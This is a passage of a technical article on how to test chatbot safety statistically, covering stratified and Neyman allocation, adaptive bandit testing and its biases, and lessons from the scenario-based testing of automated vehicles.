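| By age | 0.40% (teenagers) |
| By eating disorder | 15% (users with a disorder) |
| By both | 60% (teenagers with a disorder) |

The average risk for a broad group of users can hide a dangerous combination of traits. Very narrow groups bring back the problem of bounding the maximum risk, because the average for a group of one is that user's risk. Testers should therefore ask clinicians which combinations of traits need their own group, and publish the groups before the test.

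Group averages may hide the risk to vulnerable people who are counted in other groups, either because no group was defined for them or because they conceal the trait that defines their group, as when teenagers claim to be adults. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the whole population can still reflect their risk, because it ranks users by measured risk regardless of group, but only if the sample includes enough of them.

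## Dividing a fixed test budget among groups of users

A random sample of 1,000 users has about an even chance of missing everyone in the 0.07% who show signs of psychosis or mania. A tester would need to test about 300 people from this group without a failure to claim that the chatbot fails fewer than 1% of them. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 430,000 users.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this waste. Before the test, the tester divides the reference population into groups, called strata, and decides how many users to draw at random from each. Three hundred simulated users with signs of psychosis or mania then take 300 tests. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights each group's result by its share of real users:

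estimate = Σ W_h p̂_h,

where *W_h* is the share of real users in stratum *h* and *p̂_h* is the failure rate among the users tested there. This works like importance sampling, except that the tester fixes the number of users from each group instead of leaving it to chance. Errors in the shares carry over to the estimate in the same way.

### Neyman allocation

The tester still has to decide how many tests each group gets. If the tests are independent, the variance of the estimate is

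Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h,

where *n_h* is the number of tests in the stratum and *S_h* is the standard deviation of their outcomes. For a failure rate *p_h*, the standard deviation is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is small when almost everyone passes and largest when half fail.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, calculate how much one more test in a stratum would reduce this variance:

W_h² S_h² / n_h − W_h² S_h² / (n_h + 1) = W_h² S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)].

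Giving each test to the stratum where it most reduces the variance of the overall estimate leads to the best possible split. As tests accumulate, the reductions even out across strata, which happens when W_h S_h / n_h is about the same in every stratum. Here W_h is the stratum's size, S_h is its standard deviation, and n_h is the number of tests it gets. Each stratum should therefore get tests in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

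Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of users have a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 1% have a rate of 10%. The standard deviations are 0.0316 and 0.3, and multiplying each by the group's share of users gives 0.0313 and 0.003. The small group therefore gets 0.003 / 0.0343, or about 9% of the tests, nearly nine times its share of users.

### The best split depends on the claim

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate, but a tester may also want to make a claim about each group. Here are four ways to divide 10,000 tests between the two groups, with the standard errors in percentage points:

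| Split | Tests, large group | Tests, small group | Error, large group | Error, small group | Error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 9,900 | 100 | 0.032 | 3.0 | 0.043 |
| Neyman | 9,125 | 875 | 0.033 | 1.0 | 0.034 |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.044 |
| Equal precision | 110 | 9,890 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A proportional split would need about 16,000 tests to match the overall precision of Neyman allocation. Equal precision in each group requires tests in proportion to each group's variance, which gives the small group 99% of them. This equal-precision split is useless for estimating the overall rate, because its overall error of 0.30 points is larger than the rate itself, which is about 0.2%.

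Neyman allocation also gives very rare groups few tests. If the group with the 10% failure rate made up 0.07% of users instead of 1%, it would get only about 66 of the 10,000 tests. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety, and recommend a minimum number of tests for each.

Such minimums can have little effect on the overall standard error. Suppose a tester reserves 300 tests for each of five vulnerable groups and divides the other 8,500 by Neyman allocation. Every group still gets at least 85% of the tests it would get if all 10,000 were divided that way, so the overall standard error rises by at most 8.5%. Testers can use the ranking of profiles described earlier to help decide which groups get reserved tests.

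The split changes again if the tester wants to monitor the results continuously and keep a valid interval for every group. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) studies a design that builds the overall interval by adding the weighted widths of the group intervals. When widths shrink with the square root of the number of tests, the best split is roughly proportional to (W_h S_h)^(2/3). In the example, the small group's share of the tests rises from 9% to 17%.

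Hait shows that, with *J* groups of equal size and similar variability, giving each group its own guarantee makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide as pooling all the tests would. With four groups, the tester needs at least four times as many tests for the same overall precision, so it makes sense to decide which groups need their own guarantee before dividing the budget.

### Learning the failure rates during the test

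Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on a failure rate the tester doesn't know yet. For AI evaluations, *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot in every stratum to estimate the standard deviations, then dividing the remaining budget accordingly.

This method can badly underestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. If the pilot includes 20 users from each group in the example, there is a 98% chance that it finds no failures in the large group. That group's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more tests. But it accounts for half of all expected failures, so the final estimate would be about half the true rate.

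Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with five strata whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. They compared each method with an *oracle*, a hypothetical tester who knows each stratum's standard deviation in advance. The two-step method's average squared error was 3.8 to 37.9 times the oracle's, depending on the budget. When every stratum got the same number of tests, the error was only 1.4 to 1.5 times the oracle's.

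Their own method uses *Thompson sampling*. Before each test, it draws a plausible standard deviation for every group from the range consistent with the results so far. It then tests the group where one more test would help most if those draws were correct. A group with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another test. A pilot without failures therefore doesn't exclude a group permanently. In the simulation, where failure rates ranged from 2% to 35%, the method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the oracle's. Failure rates of 0.1% would be harder to learn.

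A tester can also guess the standard deviations from another model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller or weaker model to answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the answers varied, and gave more tests to groups with less consistent answers. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget on exam-style questions. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the method still draws questions at random within each group. The researchers also added a large constant to every guessed standard deviation, which kept the split fairly close to proportional.

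For a chatbot, the guesses could come from the previous version's failure rates in each group, but they won't always help. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that using automatic scores to divide human ratings among strata can improve or worsen the estimate, depending on the test set and the judge.

### Looking for failures instead of estimating a rate

A tester who mainly wants to find failures to fix should divide the budget differently. Statisticians call this kind of choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each group or scenario is a machine, and a failure is a payout.

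Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this approach on 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline assistant in 70 scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (taking an action that can't be reversed). Their program uses Thompson sampling to draw a plausible failure probability for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. It also uses features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it hasn't run.

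With 50 trials, the program found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that an oracle could have found, compared with 24.9% when the trials were split evenly. The program used 2.8% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while the even split used 34.2%.

A simpler rule than Thompson sampling achieved most of this gain. It usually chose the group with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, occasionally chose at random, and reached 82.1%. The adaptive methods' advantage over even spreading shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, the adaptive methods all found more than 99% of the possible total, compared with 81.2% for even spreading.

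The objective counts every failed trial, so ten failures in one scenario count as much as one failure in each of ten equally serious scenarios. A developer would usually learn more from failures in ten different scenarios. Roughly two in five trials failed in this test, but if a chatbot fails one user in 1,000, most 50-trial tests will produce no failures to learn from. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials and no failures has not been verified as safe.

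*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a fixed set meet a standard, such as a refusal rate above 80%. After each reply, a program updates its estimate of that prompt's refusal rate and chooses the prompt where another reply should most reduce the uncertainty about the count. A prompt gets few further tests if, over many attempts, the model has always refused it or nearly always answered it.

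On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this method saved 54% to 84% of the budget compared with cycling through the prompts 50 times, for required refusal rates between 50% and 80%. These savings came from a rule that uses the average of its current probability estimates rather than random draws. It saved nothing when the standard was a refusal rate above 95%, as in the main experiment.

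The difference arises because a stricter standard requires more evidence. If all refusal rates are equally likely at the start, 13 refusals in a row are enough to be 95% sure that the rate is above 80%, but it takes 58 to be 95% sure that it is above 95%. Since the model refused nearly every request almost every time, nearly every prompt needed those extra tests, and the program could save few of them. Safety claims usually concern strict standards, so the larger savings are unlikely to carry over.

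### How adaptive testing distorts failure rates

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's figures imply that the assistant failed about 44 of their program's 50 trials, compared with about 22 when the trials were spread evenly. Reporting the first result as the assistant's failure rate would make that rate look about twice as high.

Reporting each group separately doesn't fully solve this. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when groups with higher results get more tests, each group's average tends to be too low. Their simplest example has two groups and three tests. Each group gets one test, and the third goes to the group with the higher result, or to the first group if they tie.

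Suppose both groups have a true failure rate of 10%. The second group gets the third test only if it failed its first test and the first group passed. It usually passes the third test, which lowers its observed rate from 100% to 50%. If it passes its first test, it gets no more tests and its observed rate stays at 0%. High results are therefore corrected more often than low ones. On average, the second group's observed rate is about 6%, and the first group's is about 9.6%.

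Other rules have the opposite effect. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when the average crosses an upper limit biases it upward, and that selecting the group with the best result can also bias it upward. A tester who stops as soon as a group's failure rate looks alarming will therefore tend to overstate that rate. Because the direction of the bias depends on the rule, no standard correction works for every adaptive test.

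### Getting a valid estimate from an adaptive test

One remedy is to record, before each test, the probability of choosing each group. Hait then weights each result by the tested group's share of the population divided by that group's recorded probability, as in importance sampling. The weighted average remains unbiased even if the probabilities change after every result, as long as every group always has some chance of selection.

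A program that always picks the group with the highest score breaks this condition. The tester can fix this by having the program draw one user in ten at random from the whole population, as with importance sampling. With Thompson sampling, the tester has to calculate the selection probabilities, for instance by simulating the program's choice many times before each test.

A simpler remedy is to keep a separate random sample that isn't used to choose the next test. Nie and colleagues use separate data in this way to reduce the bias. A tester with 10,000 tests could use 4,000 to look for failures and 6,000 on a stratified sample with fixed numbers for each group, then calculate the failure rate only from the second set. This loses some precision, but the tester doesn't need to know how the tests in the search were chosen.

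Neither method alone allows the tester to check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good, because the usual 95% bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one after each test, built so that all of them hold in at least 95% of repetitions, which lets the tester stop at any time.

A rough version for a few planned checks needs only the exact bound. The tester allows a 2.5% chance of error at the first check and halves it at each later one, so the total stays below 5%. With no failures, the bound is 1.22% after 300 users and 0.73% after 600. A tester who had planned a single check at 600 could report 0.50%, so the option to stop early makes the bound looser.

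Kher and colleagues use Bayesian estimates to avoid fixed sample sizes. These estimates remain valid when earlier results determine the next test, but they depend on the starting beliefs. With any method, the tester should write down the stopping rule in advance. For example, the test could end when the upper bound falls below 1%, when five users have failed, or when the budget runs out.

### More users or longer histories

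A test user with a year of conversations costs far more than one with a single conversation, so the number of tests is a poor measure of the budget. If a test in stratum *h* costs *c_h*, both Hait and Morikawa and colleagues give the best split for the overall rate as

n_h ∝ W_h S_h / √c_h.

The number of tests for a group should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per test, so a group whose tests cost 25 times as much gets a fifth as many as it otherwise would. Suppose that 90% of users have short histories and a failure rate of 0.1%, while 10% have a year's history and a failure rate of 1%. Testing a user costs 1 unit with a short history and 25 with a long one, and the budget is 10,000 units. The best split for estimating the overall failure rate is about 3,640 users with short histories and 254 with long ones. The long histories are only 7% of the tests but use 64%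 of the budget. Yet 254 users are still too few to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that group is below 1%, even if the tests find no failures.

The tester also has to choose between adding another user and adding another month to an existing user's history. Another month is cheaper if creating a user takes a lot of work, but it adds less information because one person's results tend to be alike. The design effect described earlier measures this loss. If creating a user costs *a*, each simulated month costs *b*, and a user's monthly results have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the most precise average for a given budget comes from testing each user for

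m = √[(a / b) × (1 − ρ) / ρ] months.

If creating a user costs 20 times as much as adding a month of history and the correlation is 0.2, the best history length is about nine months. With a correlation of 0.5, it drops to between four and five months. If the model must reread the whole history for every reply, later months cost more than earlier ones, which favours shorter histories and more users.

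This formula treats all months as equally risky. If a chatbot becomes less careful only after ten months of emotional dependence, nine-month tests will miss it no matter how many users they include. A tester can guard against this by making long histories a stratum with a minimum number of users, even though this means departing from the formula's allocation. The chatbot and its memory system should produce these users' histories leading up to the late months.

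## Evidence from the testing of automated vehicles

Engineers who test automated vehicles have dealt with rare failures for longer than chatbot testers have. A self-driving car encounters many kinds of roads, weather and other drivers, and fatal crashes are so rare that a test drive almost never produces one. Developers first tried to show that their cars were safe by driving them long distances. They still drive long distances, but they now also rely heavily on testing chosen situations, called *scenarios*.

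### Why counting miles is not enough

In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. It used the zero-failure formula described earlier, with miles in place of users. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

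That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Other claims take much longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
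| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. A developer can realistically collect the miles needed to compare crash rates, but a car that has fewer minor crashes could still have more fatal ones. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was higher in 1994, at 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and if it keeps falling, a car that matches the drivers of 2013 may be worse than human drivers when it goes on sale.

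One objection, raised by a contributor to the mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that developers already have reasons for confidence before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds. Modest mileage can make it very unlikely that a car is extremely dangerous, but it is weak evidence against a car being slightly worse than a human driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer is 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance of the bad case drops to about 0.4%. If the bad case is instead a car twice as dangerous as a human driver, the chance drops only to about 6%.

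### Stating the conditions of use

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as highways in daylight without snow. It limits what the developer has to test and what the results apply to. The standards are also limited in scope. ISO 34502, a guide to scenario-based safety evaluation from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers only limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity, and how people interact with the vehicle's controls.

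Chatbot developers could easily adopt this practice by describing their reference population in terms that users and regulators can understand. They could state, for example, that their evidence covers adults who write in English, have memory switched on, and have accounts up to a year old.

Operating conditions are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car can detect rain or the end of a highway, but a chatbot often can't tell that a user is 15 or has an eating disorder. Vulnerable users will keep using the product even if its stated conditions exclude them, so a developer should test how well the product recognizes them and what happens when it doesn't. A chatbot standard that left out misuse would also miss much of the danger that matters.

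### From a general situation to a test

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, trace the scenario method to a research project called PEGASUS. They describe four levels of detail, which would also work for chatbots. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Vehicle | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: a description in ordinary language | A slower car cuts in on a highway | A user with a past eating disorder asks about losing weight |
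| Abstract: the same description in a form a computer can process | Two cars, two lanes, one lane change | One user, one disclosure, one later question |
| Logical: a range for each quantity | Gap of 5 to 50 metres, speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second | Age 13 to 70, disclosure 1 to 50 sessions ago |
| Concrete: one value for each quantity | Gap of 18 metres, difference of 6 metres per second | Age 17, disclosure three sessions ago |

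In the concrete driving example, the cars will collide in three seconds if neither changes speed. As with user profiles, testers can choose the values at random, cover combinations of them, or search for the most dangerous ones. Another standard, ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), sets out how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

The ranges are less informative for chatbots. Halving the gap between two cars has a predictable effect, so a test result at 18 metres is also evidence about 17 metres. Moving a user's disclosure from session three to session four might change nothing, or it might push the disclosure out of the chatbot's stored summary.

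### Weighting by exposure and speeding up the test

A scenario's contribution to the crash rate is its *exposure*, or how often it occurs per mile, multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash. If dangerous cut-ins occur once every 10,000 miles and one in 5,000 leads to a crash, they cause one crash per 50 million miles. The overall crash rate is the sum of these contributions, as long as the list of scenarios is complete and no crash is counted twice.

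Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to make such estimates faster. In *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they simulated highway traffic based on recorded driving. The surrounding cars behaved naturally almost all the time, but at a few critical moments a trained program made a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. The researchers then weighted the results to correct for the increased frequency of these manoeuvres. The resulting estimates agreed with crash rates from the unaltered simulation.

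In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the program only on the safety-critical moments of each drive, then tested a real automated vehicle in simulated traffic on test tracks. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The agreement between the two simulations shows that the weighting worked, but both simulations depend on the same model of how people drive.

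Changing a simulated user's behavior at only a few moments could solve a problem with long conversations, where multiplying a ratio for every turn leaves almost no effective sample. A tester could leave the behavior unchanged for most of a year and raise the probability of one or two steps, such as returning to the chatbot after a night of distress. The tester would still need to know how often real users take those steps.

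### Dangers that nobody listed

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from a poor specification or inadequate performance. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Similarly, a chatbot can give ordinary diet advice to someone with anorexia without any part of the software breaking.

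The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. It has a separate chapter on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. A chatbot developer can do something similar by adding the groups with too few test users and the kinds of history that the simulator can't produce to the list of untested combinations described earlier.

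The danger that remains after testing depends on how the unknown cases are distributed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which much of the risk comes from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare. If so, fixing every surprise found in testing would barely reduce the risk.

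Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000. There could be ten types of failure, each occurring once in 100,000 conversations, or 100,000 types, each occurring once in a billion. A test of one million conversations finds about 100 failures either way. With ten types, each will appear about ten times, and fixing them removes practically all the risk. With 100,000 types, nearly all the failures will be different, and fixing all 100 removes only 0.1% of the risk.

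A tester can tell these situations apart by counting the types of failure that appeared exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of tests gives the Good-Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type. The estimate is close to zero in the first version and about one in 10,000 in the second, the same as the original failure rate. The estimate depends on how the tester groups failures into types. Retraining a chatbot on one failure may also prevent similar ones, in which case retraining would work better than the example suggests.

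### What regulators require and companies do

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor vehicles after release. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

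Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules emphasized a *safety case* rather than a single performance threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A chatbot developer could use one to combine what no single test provides, such as a confidence bound for adults, a separate result for teenagers and a monitoring plan.

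The rules take two forms, a global technical regulation and a regulation for approving vehicles. Countries are expected to start bringing the global technical regulation into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the approval regulation, so that regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

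*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with experts from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated vehicles. Most said they start with software simulations, then gradually add real components and, later, whole vehicles. Simulation lets them run many rare or hazardous scenarios, while tracks and public roads reveal problems with sensors, timing and other road users. Chatbot testers could similarly start with the bare model, then test the full product with its memory system, and finally release it to a small share of users.

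The experts had no settled way to decide when they had tested enough. They combined formal requirements, measured performance, mileage and engineering judgement, and some said that time and money also limited testing. None reported an established method for deciding whether the scenarios were complete or realistic enough. One warned that critical scenarios generated by AI can be unlike real driving. Automated searches for chatbot failures commonly face a similar objection.

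The researchers found seven of the nine experts through their existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests. Still, the gap they describe also appears in official guidance. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), a French ministry document, quotes a UN requirement for adequate coverage of relevant, critical and complex scenarios, but does not address how to check that a set of scenarios is complete. Chatbot testers therefore can't adopt a coverage threshold from the car industry.

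### Where the comparison is weak

A driving simulator can calculate a braking distance from the laws of physics, and engineers can check the result on a track, but no equation predicts what someone with anorexia will do after reading a diet plan. Chatbot testers do have the advantage that a chatbot can receive exactly the same text in a test as in real use, whereas simulated cameras only approximate what real cameras would record. A chatbot test therefore differs from real use mainly in its simulated user.

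Song and colleagues' interviewees judged a simulator by how well it suited its purpose, and chatbot testers should do the same. A crude simulated user may be good enough for checking whether the memory system retrieves something a user disclosed, but useless for studying emotional dependence. A developer could apply the UN's demand for credible test environments by comparing simulated users with real users from the same group before relying on the simulated ones.

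Chatbot testing also lacks a good public counterpart to recorded traffic. A car with sensors can record how strangers drive, but conversations with a chatbot are private. Recordings also go out of date faster when people adapt to the system. If a chatbot refuses a user's questions after the user mentions an illness, the user may stop mentioning it, so a change in the chatbot's behaviour changes the histories that the next test should include. Other drivers also adapt to automated cars, but much of their reaction happens within seconds, so a simulator can include it.

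A crash is also easier to recognize than an unsafe reply. Observers will rarely disagree about whether a car crashed, but the clinicians who rated replies from OpenAI's models often disagreed. Crash statistics are still imperfect. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported.

The harm may also appear long after the conversation. If a relapse takes three months and the developer replaces the model after six weeks, the evidence arrives after that version is gone. By then the user may have changed treatment, lost a job or used another chatbot. Monitoring after release is still one of the most useful lessons from automated vehicles, but it has to cover both the chatbot's replies and what later happens to users. Developers can use classifiers to look for unsafe replies immediately and survey volunteers over several months to look for later harm.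 The surveys need to record which versions each person used.

Chatbot developers have no equivalent of human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nobody has measured how often friends, magazines or search engines give advice about weight that is dangerous for the person receiving it. A developer can compare a new version with the old one, but that comparison doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

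### Cheap, parallel and repeatable tests

The vehicle industry's main problem is that road tests are slow and dangerous. A chatbot developer could reply that this hardly applies to chatbots, because thousands of simulated conversations can run at once without endangering anyone. The developer would need about 300 million conversations without a failure to show that fewer than one in 100 million fails. If 10,000 run at a time and each takes two minutes, the test lasts about 42 days, or six minutes if the limit is one failure in 10,000.

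Chatbot tests are also easier to repeat than vehicle tests. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described critical vehicle failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce. A chatbot developer can restore the same model, memory and conversation, then generate the next reply 200 times to see how often the chatbot fails. The developer can also run the same tests on every new version, so frequent model replacement is much less of a problem for failures that show up in the text.

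Car companies can also run simulations cheaply and in parallel, but they still need to test on tracks and roads. More conversations reduce the statistical error but don't make the simulated users more realistic or the judge more accurate. Checking the judge would also take clinicians 250,000 hours if they reviewed one in 100 of the 300 million conversations for five minutes each. For most developers, a smaller test with better-checked simulated users and ratings would probably be more useful.
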